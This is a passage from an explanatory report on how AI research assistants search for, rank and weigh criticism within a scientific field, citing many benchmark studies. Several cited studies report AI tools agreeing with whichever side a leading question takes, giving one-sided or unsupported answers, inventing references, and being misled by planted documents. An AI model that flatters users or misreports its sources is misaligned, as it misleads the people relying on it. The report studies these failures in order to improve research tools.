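In a further test, Fan and colleagues removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the models had no search. They conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But the score could also have fallen because models dropped correct guesses that the misleading pages didn't support, which would mean they relied on search too much. The traced queries are better evidence for the conclusion, though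 a human expert would also base many queries on prior knowledge.

The new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, is designed to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before Fan and colleagues built it, on subjects such as films, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws. Without search, all 11 models scored under 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, a drop of 14 to 36 points per model. People who tried both sets solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions were no harder for people, who had to search for the answers in both sets.

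This is good evidence that scores on older search tests partly measure memory. It applies to research disputes only by analogy, because each question has one short answer and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of a field's critiques an agent would find. Its agents had an easier job than the foundation's assistant in one respect, because they knew from the question that there was something to look for.

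### When newer dates win

A different bias can arise after the search, when many systems pass the results through a reranker, a model that reorders them by relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models as rerankers: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model ranked 100 passages for a query, then ranked them again after the researchers added a false publication date to each passage. The last-place passage was dated 1 January 2025, the one above it a year earlier, and so on up to the top passage, dated 1926.

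Every model moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. The average year of the top ten passages rose by 0.8 years (Qwen2.5 72B on one set of queries) to 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B on the other). Larger models were generally less affected. In a separate test on the four open models, Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, gave the passage the model preferred an old date and the other a new one, and asked the model to choose again. The models switched their choice in 9% to 25% of pairs.

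The 4.8-year shift is smaller than it sounds. The dates spanned a century, and completely reversing the list would have moved the average date of the top ten by 90 years. Replacing the passage at rank 10 with one from about rank 58 is enough to produce a shift of 4.8 years. The design also put the oldest dates at the top, so any disturbance of the order, even a random one, would have made the top ten look newer. Fang and colleagues report no run with a neutral label in place of the dates, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from a preference for newer material and how much from instability in the ranking.

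Newer work points the same way, with some complications. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares the pages that AI answer engines cite with Google's results. For questions about cars, the median age of dated pages was 148 to 217 days for the answer engines and 493 days for Google. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence in artificial cases and found that they relied on how recent the evidence was more consistently than on explicit information about its reliability. This is a poor way to weigh a field's self-critiques, because a careful experiment from last year should usually outweigh a casual remark from last week.

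A lasting preference for new material can also weaken a model's knowledge of old disputes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), on legal question answering, describes earlier research in which models were much more accurate on modern court cases than on nineteenth-century ones. The models were also less accurate when more years separated a decision from the one that overruled it.

Yet models can also rely far too heavily on an old document. When Ahmed and colleagues showed models a single outdated source, it overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's, even with no instruction to trust it. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, it overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. They also took 50 reversals and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, so that the same document was valid in one case and out of date in the other, but this made little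 difference.

The two findings are compatible if models use dates mainly to choose between rival documents. A model given two sources tends to favor the newer one, but a model given only one has to infer that something may have replaced it, and it usually doesn't. An assistant whose search returns AxBench but none of the replies is in the second situation.

### Do models prefer old work or new work?

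*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model tends to suggest recent references, which appears to contradict Liu and colleagues. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers from 1999 to 2021, across the sciences and humanities, and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. The suggestions were newer overall than the papers' actual references.

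But only about 43% of the suggested works could be matched to real ones. The unmatched references, which Algaba and colleagues treat as non-existent, caused the tilt towards recent years. The matched references had the same median year as the researchers' references and under-represented the most recent period. GPT-4o seems to have learned that papers cite recent work without remembering enough recent work to cite. It mostly remembered famous work, with over 60% of the real references among the 1% most cited in their field and year.

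Liu and colleagues excluded unmatched references when measuring age, which removes most of the conflict. The human baselines also differ. Algaba and colleagues used papers that were several years old when GPT-4o came out, so the model could have seen nearly everything those papers cited. The newer study's baseline comes from researchers who wrote after the models' cutoffs, in a fast-moving discipline.

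| Study | Task | Baseline | Effect on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Suggest references from memory | Citations in papers from 2025 | Older, especially for contrasting citations |
| Algaba and colleagues, all references | Suggest references from memory | Citations in papers from 1999–2021 | Newer |
| Algaba and colleagues, real references only | Suggest references from memory | Citations in papers from 1999–2021 | Same median year |
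| Fang and colleagues | Rank passages with false dates | The model's ranking without dates | Newer-dated passages rise |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Answer with one outdated document | The model's answer without it | The outdated answer often wins |

So a model can prefer recent sources even when its own knowledge is out of date, and the preference doesn't make up for it. A reranker can promote only what the search returned. If the query was just "sparse autoencoders", the results may include a tutorial from November 2026 but no critique. If they do include the reply that Arad and colleagues published in May 2025, a preference for new dates could push it below the tutorial.

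Ahmed and colleagues did get models to switch to the current answer by stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying. Qwen2.5 72B switched in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Research papers rarely carry such a notice, and the first page of AxBench has none about the serious reply to its steering scores that appeared four months later. An assistant would have to find the reply and write the notice itself.

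## Searching for a field's self-criticism

A model retains little of a field's recent criticism from training, so an assistant has to find most of it by searching. In published tests, the best agents found between a fifth and a half of the papers that experts had used. None of those tests was about critiques. Critiques are probably harder to find because researchers publish them in scattered places and search tools rank pages by topic.

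### Where researchers publish self-critiques

In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, AxBench and the reply by Arad and colleagues were papers, but Google DeepMind announced its negative results in a post, and Anthropic's team described its change of direction in an update. An assistant that searched only an academic database would probably have found the papers and missed the post and the update.

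| Form of self-critique | Do academic indexes cover it? | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and letters in journals | Usually, as separate records | Search for the criticised paper's title with "comment" or "reply" |
| Negative results and replication reports | Yes, if they are papers or preprints | Search for the method's name with words for failure |
| Position papers | Usually | Search for the field's name with "position" or "rethinking" |
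| Open peer reviews | The paper, but rarely its reviews | Open the paper's page on the review site |
| Forum posts and their comments | Rarely | Use general web search and the forum's own search |
| Talks | Rarely, unless a paper goes with them | Search for the speaker, then for slides or a transcript |

Academic indexes such as Web of Science and Semantic Scholar collect papers and their reference lists, so a forum post that criticises a paper and links to it usually won't appear among the paper's citations. This is a serious gap for AI alignment, where researchers hold much of their debate on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The best objection is sometimes in a comment below a post, followed by the author's reply. A tool that passes only the start of a page to the model will cut off both.

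Open peer reviews are also easy to overlook, because citation indexes list only the final paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview, where anyone can read the specialists' objections and the authors' replies.

### How often papers criticise the work they cite

An assistant can look for criticism of a paper in the papers that cite it, but few citations are critical. For *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) had immunologists label 15,000 citations, marking as negative those that reported a failed replication, a disagreement or an inconsistency. They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all 762,355 citations in ten years of the *Journal of Immunology*. It classed 2.4% of them as negative, and 7.1% of the cited papers received at least one negative citation.

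*Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) found a much lower rate across nearly four million articles from all fields. The researchers searched sentences that cite other work for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversy", and counted 0.31% of those sentences as disagreement. The rate was 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science, the lowest of the five broad fields.

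Lamers and colleagues deliberately undercounted disagreement. They tried 65 phrase searches and kept only the 23 for which two human coders both accepted at least 80% of a sample as real disagreement. When Catalini and colleagues checked 2,860 citations in mathematics papers by hand, they found that 1.7% were negative, so the true rate in computer science may be far above 0.06%. The ranking of fields is probably more reliable than the rates. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) also raises the possibility that computer scientists avoid attacking individual papers in citations. It therefore classified AI papers by their main message, which is a better guide to where criticism in AI might be.

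Both rates are well below the 19% of researchers' citations that Liu and colleagues classed as contrasting, so an assistant that filters for contrasting citations will get many routine comparisons of methods along with the objections.

Suppose again that 1,500 papers each cite the founding paper of the foundation's hypothetical tool once. At the immunology rate, about 36 of those citations would be critical. An assistant that opened 30 of the citing papers at random would have a 48% chance of finding no criticism. At the rate Lamers and colleagues measured for computer science, about one of the 1,500 citations would be critical.

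Following references from one paper to the next is also a poor way to find criticism. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) studied more than 3,000 critical letters, which journals publish specifically to dispute an earlier paper, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. In the three general journals, only about 10% of citations to a criticised paper in the first years after the letter were accompanied by a citation to the letter. In the physics journals, the figure was about 15%. Both figures fell over time. The original authors' replies were even less visible.

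These letters should be among the easiest critiques to find, since they appeared in prominent journals and named their target. Critiques in blog posts may well be harder to find. An assistant can't use citation counts to detect criticism, because criticised papers went on gaining citations about as fast as similar papers without letters. Chen and colleagues suggest that most citing authors never saw the criticism. They also mention a case in which researchers often cited a critical article in support of the paper it criticised, so an assistant needs to read a critique before relying on another paper's description of it.

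The letter cites the paper it criticises, so a complete list of citing works would normally include it, but it is hard to pick out from hundreds of others. Papers that cited both the letter and the criticised paper tended to be slightly closer in topic to the criticised paper than other citing papers were. In *Nature*, their average similarity ranked at the 59th percentile, where the 50th would mean no difference.

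Catalini and colleagues found that in the first five years after an immunology paper's publication, negative citations came disproportionately from other immunology journals and from people connected to the cited authors, such as their co-authors and co-authors of co-authors. Much of a field's criticism therefore comes from people an assistant can list by name.

### What goes wrong at each step of a search

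A search can lose a critique at any of four steps: the query, the index, the ranking and the final selection.

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on these losses. The researchers asked 184 lead authors of 207 recent computer science papers which earlier papers had helped their project or could have helped. The lead authors also approved 894 descriptions of the questions they had faced at the start. Search systems then had to find the helpful papers among about 191,000, using only the question. The benchmark is about inspiration, but the lead authors often credited a paper for revealing a limitation, which is close to what a self-critique does.

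The best retriever, a search tool that ranks the whole collection once for each query, placed 48% of the wanted papers in its top 20. The best agent reached 42%, although it could call a similar retriever repeatedly and reason about the results. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, older models whose training ended before any of the 207 papers came out. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model that may have seen most of the papers in training, reached about 50%.

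An agent's follow-up queries can drift away from the subject. For a benchmark question about how AI agents could use past experience, the retriever's top 30 results included three of the four wanted papers, but the GPT-4.1 agent moved on to general queries about transfer learning and never saw any of them. In general, the first query found about two thirds of the wanted papers that an agent saw. Follow-up queries sometimes help, and in another case an agent's second query found a paper that the retriever had ranked below 100th. But having GPT-4.1 reword or expand the question did not consistently improve recall.

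An assistant that is asked about sparse autoencoders could drift in the same way. If its first results are about training them, it may search next for better training methods, and it could read 50 papers without learning that anyone doubts sparse autoencoders themselves.

A search can only find what its index contains. Many tools leave out most posts and talks, and index only a paper's title and abstract. In immunology, 84% of negative citations were in the "Results and Discussion" section, so an index of abstracts would miss most of them. Paywalls are another obstacle. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found that 37% of the real papers their agents cited were closed to the public.

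### Why similar texts need not disagree

The ranking step usually uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent texts. A model produces these lists, giving similar ones to texts on similar subjects. The tool then calculates the cosine similarity between the query's list q and each document's list d, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

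The sentences "Sparse autoencoders improve steering" and "Sparse autoencoders do not improve steering" have opposite meanings, but their embeddings are likely to be close because they mention the same tool and task and share most of their words. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine. A search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom returns papers that mention both, whether they support the claim, refute it or study something else.

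Similarity search can return critical papers, but it gives them no priority over the far more numerous papers that use or extend a method. If 3% of the papers on a topic are critical and the ranking ignores which side they take, the top 20 results will contain 0.6 critical papers on average. Many searches would return none, and the results would still look relevant. Skycak, in *An Interview Question for LLM Research Assistants*, suggests testing assistants on "learning styles", a subject where this would mislead them. Plenty of online material favours adapting teaching to pupils' learning styles, but research doesn't support the practice.

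Rasheed and colleagues argue from how embeddings work and do not report an experiment. In a related measurement, Kim and colleagues found that the papers authors had rejected as unhelpful were at least as similar to the question as the ones they had credited, both in shared words and in embeddings. This shows that similarity can't pick out the useful papers once the topic matches. It doesn't show that similarity is useless across a whole collection, because the rejected papers were already on the authors' shortlist, either cited by the finished paper or ranked highly by a retriever.

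A reranker that reads the query and the document together could in principle recognise disagreement, but only among the papers on its list. When Kim and colleagues added the missing papers to a reranker's list, stronger models gained more than weaker ones, so the steps that build the list matter more as the model improves.

Agents also find wanted papers and then omit them from their final answers. On one question, an o3 agent's first search returned two of the four wanted papers, one of them at the top of the results, but its final ranking included neither. Across the benchmark, 70% of the wanted papers were in the retriever's top 100. The GPT-4.1 tool-calling agent, which searches and then scores what it finds, put 57% of these in its own top 20, and the o3 deep research agent put 48% in its own.

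Some of that loss occurred before selection, because the agents' searches never returned about half of the wanted papers. Poor understanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. When GPT-4.1 explained why the wanted papers in its top 20 could help, its explanation matched the author's in 76% of cases. That is an upper estimate, because GPT-4.1 also judged the match.

### How much agents find

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, measured the recall of seven deep research agents on whole research topics. They used 72 highly cited surveys about language models, in which experts had sorted 3,815 papers into categories. In November and December 2025, they gave the agents the title of each survey and asked them to collect and organise the relevant papers. OpenAI's agent, built on o3, found the most, 20.9% of the categorised papers. Four of the seven found less than 7%.

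Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents, describing the topic without giving the survey's title and telling them not to copy existing surveys.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Papers listed per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 20.9% | 29.3% | 35 |
| Qwen (2025) | 4.4% | 7.8% | 43 |
| Kimi K3 (re-test) | 20.9% | 18.7% | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (re-test) | 23.8% | 13.7% | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (re-test) | 25.1% | 8.0% | 171 |

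The newer agents achieved higher recall mainly by listing more papers. Qwen3.8-Max listed nearly five times as many papers as o3, and its recall was four percentage points higher.

These scores somewhat understate what the agents can do. The surveys contained 53 papers on average and o3 listed only 35, so even a perfect list would have found only about two thirds of them. Another group of experts would have chosen different papers, so some of the papers counted as mistakes were probably relevant. The prompts also limited three of the weaker agents to papers available as arXiv preprints, and because of a template error, Gemini's prompt described every survey as being about language model alignment. However, o3's score of 20.9% was higher than its average of 17.8% over three runs.

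Romanov and colleagues set a narrower task and got higher recall. Their agents had to find the 19 experimental papers behind a table in a 2006 review, on how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Seven agents each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the papers on average, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 38.9%, but its individual runs ranged from 37% to 74%. Two agents also invented references, which made up 45% of the distinct papers Qwen3.7-Plus cited and 29% of those GLM-5.2 cited.

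Neither study includes the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better. But surveys and reviews tend to cite their field's established work, so a negative result in a workshop paper or an objection in a comment thread is probably harder to find than most of the papers in these tests.

Suppose a field has five published self-critiques and an assistant has a 21% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it judges the field without finding any of them is 0.79⁵, or about 31%.

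The misses are correlated, though. Critiques of one method tend to use the same vocabulary, appear in the same places and cite each other, so an assistant that finds one is more likely to find the others. The chance of missing all five is also higher, for example if they are all on a forum that the assistant's search tool doesn't cover. In the extreme case, where the assistant finds either all five or none, the average recall is still 21% but the chance of finding none is 79%.

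Differences between fields have a similar effect. Suppose recall is 40% in half of all fields and 2% in the other half, which again averages 21%. The chance of finding none of five critiques is then about 8% in the first half and 90% in the second, or 49% overall. For a field that publishes its self-criticism in unusual places, the chance of missing all five could be much higher than 31%.

### A search procedure

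The evidence suggests a better search procedure, although no published study appears to have tested it as a whole. The assistant first lists the field's main claims, its founding papers and the different names for its methods. It then searches in several ways, keeping a separate list of what each one finds.

The first route is to search for failure and disagreement. The assistant should combine the method's name with words a critic would use, such as "negative results", "simple baseline", "does not replicate" or "sanity check". Lamers and colleagues tested phrases that signal disagreement. Both of their coders judged that 95% of the sentences found with "no consensus" searches expressed real disagreement, compared with 89% for "controversy" and related words, 82% for "debate" and 20% for "contrast" on its own. Such phrases are rare in computer science, so an assistant working on AI should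 also search for the ways researchers in that field report failure, such as saying that a simple method "outperforms" the one in question.

Search queries should cover a method's purpose as well as its name. Searching for "sparse autoencoder limitations" might miss Cammarata's essay on neurons, while "are neurons interpretable" would be more likely to find it.

The second route is through forward citations, the papers that cite a given work. For each founding paper, the assistant retrieves as complete a list of these as it can, finds the sentences that contain the citation, and classifies each by its purpose, as Liu and colleagues did. The citation index scite already labels many citations in a similar way. Papers from the first few years after publication are a good place to start, because a first negative citation is most likely then. The assistant needs the full text, not just the abstract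 and introduction.

The assistant should use this filter to decide what to read first and shouldn't permanently discard anything based on it. Automatic labels of a citation's purpose can be poor guides to its importance. Kim and colleagues found that only 46% of the papers that authors credited for their central question, and 34% of those credited for narrower questions, were labeled as used or extended by the later work.

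In the third route, the assistant lists the founding papers' authors and their frequent co-authors, then searches for what they have written or said since, including posts, talks and interviews. This route would have led from Gemma Scope to the negative results that Smith and colleagues posted. Reference lists are a poor place to look for such changes of mind. Lamers and colleagues found disagreement 2.4 times as often when authors cited other people's work as when they cited their own.

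The assistant then searches for replies to every critique it has found. It checks papers that cite the critique, later work by the criticized authors, and comments below a post, and it searches for the critique's title together with "reply", "response" or "rebuttal". Replies need a separate search because they are harder to find than critiques. Replies can get replies too, so the assistant repeats the search for each one.

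Finally, the assistant opens every item, including those from a curated catalogue such as the Shallow Review, to confirm that it exists and contains the objection attributed to it. This also guards against invented references like those Romanov and colleagues found. The assistant should record each critique's date, target and any replies, and keep that record until it has finished writing, so that a relevant paper can't drop out unnoticed at the selection step.

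### When to stop searching

The assistant can't know how many critiques it has missed, but it can estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch are marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

Suppose the failure queries find 12 critiques and the forward citations find 10, with 6 on both lists. The two routes have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different critiques. Of the 10 that the citations found, the queries had also found 6, which suggests that the queries find about 60% of all critiques. If 12 is 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general, the estimate is

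N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each route and m is the number found by both. About four critiques therefore remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the routes had shared five critiques instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven unseen. If they had shared seven, it would be about 17, with two unseen. A standard approximation gives a 95% range with an upper end of about 25. The lower end can't be less than the 16 already found.

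The method also makes four assumptions:

- The set of critiques doesn't change between the two searches.
- The assistant can tell when two items are the same critique, and it has removed items that aren't critiques at all. A preprint and its published version should count once.
- The routes are independent, so finding a critique by one route makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up by the other.
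- Within each route, every critique is equally easy to find.

The first two are fairly easy to satisfy in a search that takes a few hours. The other two usually fail, because every route finds prominent critiques more easily than obscure ones. Suppose a field has 40 critiques, 16 prominent and 24 obscure, and each route finds 70% of the prominent ones but only 5% of the obscure ones. On average, two routes would each find about 12 critiques, with about 8 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 19, less than half the true number, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

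Searching by very different routes reduces the problem. Repeating the same search with a second model probably helps less, since models tend to resemble each other. When Zhang and colleagues had models and people sort the same papers into categories, models from different companies agreed with each other about twice as much as two human annotators did. If models also search alike, they will miss the same critiques, and the large overlap in what they find will make the search look more complete than it is.

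The rule also works only if each route finds a reasonable share of the critiques. If a field has 20 critiques and each route finds only 21% of them, the two lists will contain about four each and share about one, which is too few for a useful estimate. If the lists share none, the formula produces no estimate, and the assistant should conclude that its searches are weak. A small alignment agenda with only five self-critiques may never provide enough data, in which case the assistant can follow every route and read everything it finds.

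In the example, four unseen critiques out of 20 would justify trying the third route, through the field's leading researchers. Suppose it returns eight critiques, all among the 16 already found. If four others existed and were just as easy to find, this would happen only about 10% of the time, so the assistant could reasonably stop. If the third route instead turned up three new critiques, the assistant should revise its estimate and continue, especially if they raise new objections. The same calculation is worth running on distinct objections as well as on documents, because a fifth paper making a familiar complaint is unlikely to change the verdict.

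How many critiques the assistant can acceptably miss depends on the decision its search will inform. A foundation that is about to end a field's funding should ask for a longer search than a student who wants an overview. In either case, the assistant should report which routes it followed, how many critiques it found and how many it may have missed.

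## Weighing criticism against the field's replies

Once the foundation's assistant has found the main critiques of a field and the replies to them, it must still decide how far each critique should lower its verdict. Human reviewers often change their minds at this stage. According to *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), 29.7% of reviews showed a different overall score after the authors replied.

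Language models can usually tell whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a hypothesis. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and less confident after refuting evidence, though the size of the change differed widely between models. Experiments also show that research agents often give one document far too much weight or leave one side out of the report.

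### One-sided reports

*DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited public AI search and research tools in August 2025 using 303 questions, including 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. The debate questions leaned towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and labelled them as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it was worded with the highest level of confidence.

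An answer needed only one opposing sentence to avoid being counted as one-sided, yet the deep research modes of five products gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% (GPT-5) and 94.8% (Copilot) of the debate questions. The problem is avoidable, since You.com's ARI, which listed about 200 sources per answer, gave no one-sided answers. Fewer than 20% of the deep research modes' answers sounded overconfident, compared with 81.6% for Perplexity's ordinary search, but a cautious tone can make a one-sided report harder to recognise.

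Many statements also lacked support in the sources the tools listed. The share ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures are rough, because the AI judge's decisions correlated with human ones at only 0.62, and the software could not open about 15% of the pages.

The leading questions explain some of the one-sidedness, since asking why something can't work invites a list of reasons. GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate question, agreeing with the user each time. A programme officer who asks why a field is a poor investment should expect a one-sided answer too, and would do better to ask what critics have said and how the field responded.

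### One document against the rest

*DRNoise* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps a correct conclusion after reading a document that contradicts it. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must piece together an answer from records. For example, it may have to work out which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two chains of records lead to the right supplier. A second version of the task adds one ordinary-looking document, such as a trade review, that simply names the wrong one.

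Four strong models solved 82% to 96% of the original tasks, and the extra document cut their accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%.

GPT-5.4 had found at least one true record in every altered task, so it always had some of the counterevidence. But it searched only 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1, and it gathered a complete chain of records in only 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, so its main weakness was stopping too early. Early stopping doesn't explain every failure, because in two of three runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after an explicit refutation had appeared.

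In a single-run comparison, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score on the altered tasks from 12 to 28. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to between 64 and 67, but only someone who already knew about the trap would write that instruction. Replacing one chain of records with a document that directly stated the true answer raised the score to 63.

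The last result matters most for judging a field. A critique's conclusion is often in its title, while the field's defence may be spread across several later papers that never mention the critique. An assistant should look for an explicit reply and, if there is none, write out the defence those papers imply before it reaches a verdict. The comparison with *DRNoise* is limited because the planted documents were false, while many critiques are true.

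Appearance also affected how far agents trusted a document. Among the tasks GPT-5.4 had originally solved, it adopted the false answer in 84% when the document looked like a trade review and in 54% when it looked like a hedged, anonymous forum post. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 100 research tasks with planted documents supporting false conclusions. Across six agent set-ups, 61.0% of reports adopted the conclusion when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Judging documents by their appearance is a useful rule of thumb on the open web but a poor one for AI alignment, where a careful reply to a published paper may exist only as a forum post.

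One planted document led to false conclusions in 54.7% of reports, and five led to only slightly more, 58.3%. An assistant may therefore react to one critique almost as strongly as to five independent ones.

A single document can also work in the field's favour. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used neutrally worded questions to ask models to choose a side on 107 contentious issues from ProCon. They gave the models either no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture or a balanced set. Five models faced all the issues, and four others faced the ten on which the first five disagreed most. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in 100% of its answers after reading only arguments against it. When the researchers included one argument in favour, opposition fell to 6.7%.

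A single dissenting argument moved the answers of eight of the nine models by more than 50% on at least one issue. These were extreme cases, and the five models tested on every issue scored between 5 and 7 on a 0-to-100 scale of openness to argument. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The models at least respond to what an argument is about. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) moved five models towards one side of 30 questions by showing them only arguments for that side. Arguments borrowed from other questions had less effect. But responding to relevant arguments is easier than telling good ones from bad ones, and an assistant that has read five sound critiques might still abandon them after one weak reply.

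### Does searching for critiques first bias the verdict?

The search procedure described earlier has the assistant look for failure and disagreement before replies. A defender of the field could object that this order biases the assistant, which will either read the replies as excuses or not read them.

Xiao and Yu (2026) provide good evidence for this worry in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave ten models questions about fictional worlds and let them search a small set of short documents. The first search result was either a document supporting the wrong answer or one supporting the right answer. Nine of the models were clearly more likely to give the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Even in trials where GPT-5.6 Sol had opened the document supporting the right answer, it gave the wrong answer 69% of the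 time.

The order of real studies matters too. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 200 questions from medical reviews and scored each study from −1 to 1 by which side it supported. They ranked the same studies with either supporting or opposing evidence first. The average score of the studies an agent read differed by 0.24 between the two rankings. The agents used small, older models and searched for only four rounds, with about 16 studies available per question, so the effect should shrink for an assistant that reads nearly everything. In *DeepRewind* (2026), early contradictory evidence harmed a GPT-4o research agent more than early supporting or irrelevant evidence did.

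However, the alternative orders also have problems. Zhu and colleagues varied when an agent saw a misleading document. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when it saw the document before starting its research, 44.2% when it saw it midway, and 85.5% when it saw it just before writing. An assistant that reads critiques last may therefore be more easily misled by a bad one. Making no special search for critiques is not neutral either, since language models tend to cite less criticism than researchers do.

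Xiao and Yu's results seem to show agents favouring the first document they read, and those of Zhu and colleagues seem to show them favouring the last. Both results would make sense if agents tend to believe whatever they have had little chance to check. Xiao and Yu allowed only three searches or page openings per question, and an agent that receives a document just before the writing step has no time to check it. If so, the order of the search matters less than whether the assistant goes on to look for the other side.

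The best answer to the objection is therefore to search for replies as thoroughly as for critiques. Replies are harder to find, so running the same number of queries for each won't be enough. The assistant should keep searching until it is about as likely to have found the replies as the critiques, which will usually mean spending more time on the replies. It should look for responses to the specific critique, because the founding papers already provide general praise.

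The assistant can then weigh both sides in a separate step, with all the evidence in front of it. When Xiao and Yu supplied the full evidence at the start, they found no clear effect of order in nine of the ten models. But for legal arguments, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed a model's conclusion in 11% to 58% of trials. As a precaution, the assistant can run the weighing step twice, once with the critiques first and once with the replies first. If the verdict changes, it should report that the evidence did not settle the matter.

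The wording of the request needs the same care. When the user suggested a wrong answer in Xiao and Yu's experiments, accuracy fell by more than 40 points for the two GPT-5.6 models but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Telling an assistant to show that a field has failed makes a similar suggestion. These precautions draw on separate experiments, and their combined effect on verdicts about real fields is unknown.

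### The penalty on candour

An assistant that searches evenly can still be unfair if it treats the existence of self-critiques as a bad sign, because researchers differ in how willingly they publish doubts about their own work. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers discuss no limitations at all, and suggests that authors fear rejection if they admit major weaknesses.

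AI reviewers give authors more reason for that fear. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers tended to score papers that mainly exposed failures, risks or limitations lower than papers that proposed methods, even when human experts had rated the two groups about equally. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), every AI reviewer preferred papers rewritten to sound confident over the same papers rewritten to sound unsure. Both results concern single papers, but an assistant that judges a field by reading its papers could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale.

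Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers in a candid field publish self-critiques with probability 0.9 if their work is unsound and 0.6 if it is sound. In a guarded field, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. Before searching, the assistant assigns each field a 0.5 probability of being sound.

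If it finds self-critiques in the candid field, the probability that the work is unsound is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

If it finds none in the guarded field, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

| Field | Published self-critiques | Probability that the work is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Yes | 60% |
| Candid | No | 20% |
| Guarded | Yes | 86% |
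| Guarded | No | 42% |

Self-critiques are evidence of problems in both fields, but much stronger evidence in the guarded one, where researchers with sound work hardly ever publish them. An assistant that ignored this difference in candour and applied the guarded field's rates to both would put the candid field at 86% instead of 60%, widening the gap between the two fields from 18 percentage points to 43. A foundation that acted on this would punish researchers for being open and soon teach them to keep their doubts to themselves.

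The table assumes the assistant finds any self-critiques that exist. If it had a 50% chance of finding them, finding none in the candid field would leave the probability at 44%, not 20%.

To correct for candour, the assistant needs to know how often people in the field publish criticism of work that turns out to be sound. It could estimate this from older methods in the same field whose value is no longer in doubt, but a young alignment agenda may have no such history. Researchers may also publish mild criticism just to look candid. Such criticism is equally likely whether the work is sound or unsound, so the calculation correctly leaves the probability unchanged. But the assistant can recognise such criticism only by reading it and finding out what happened next.

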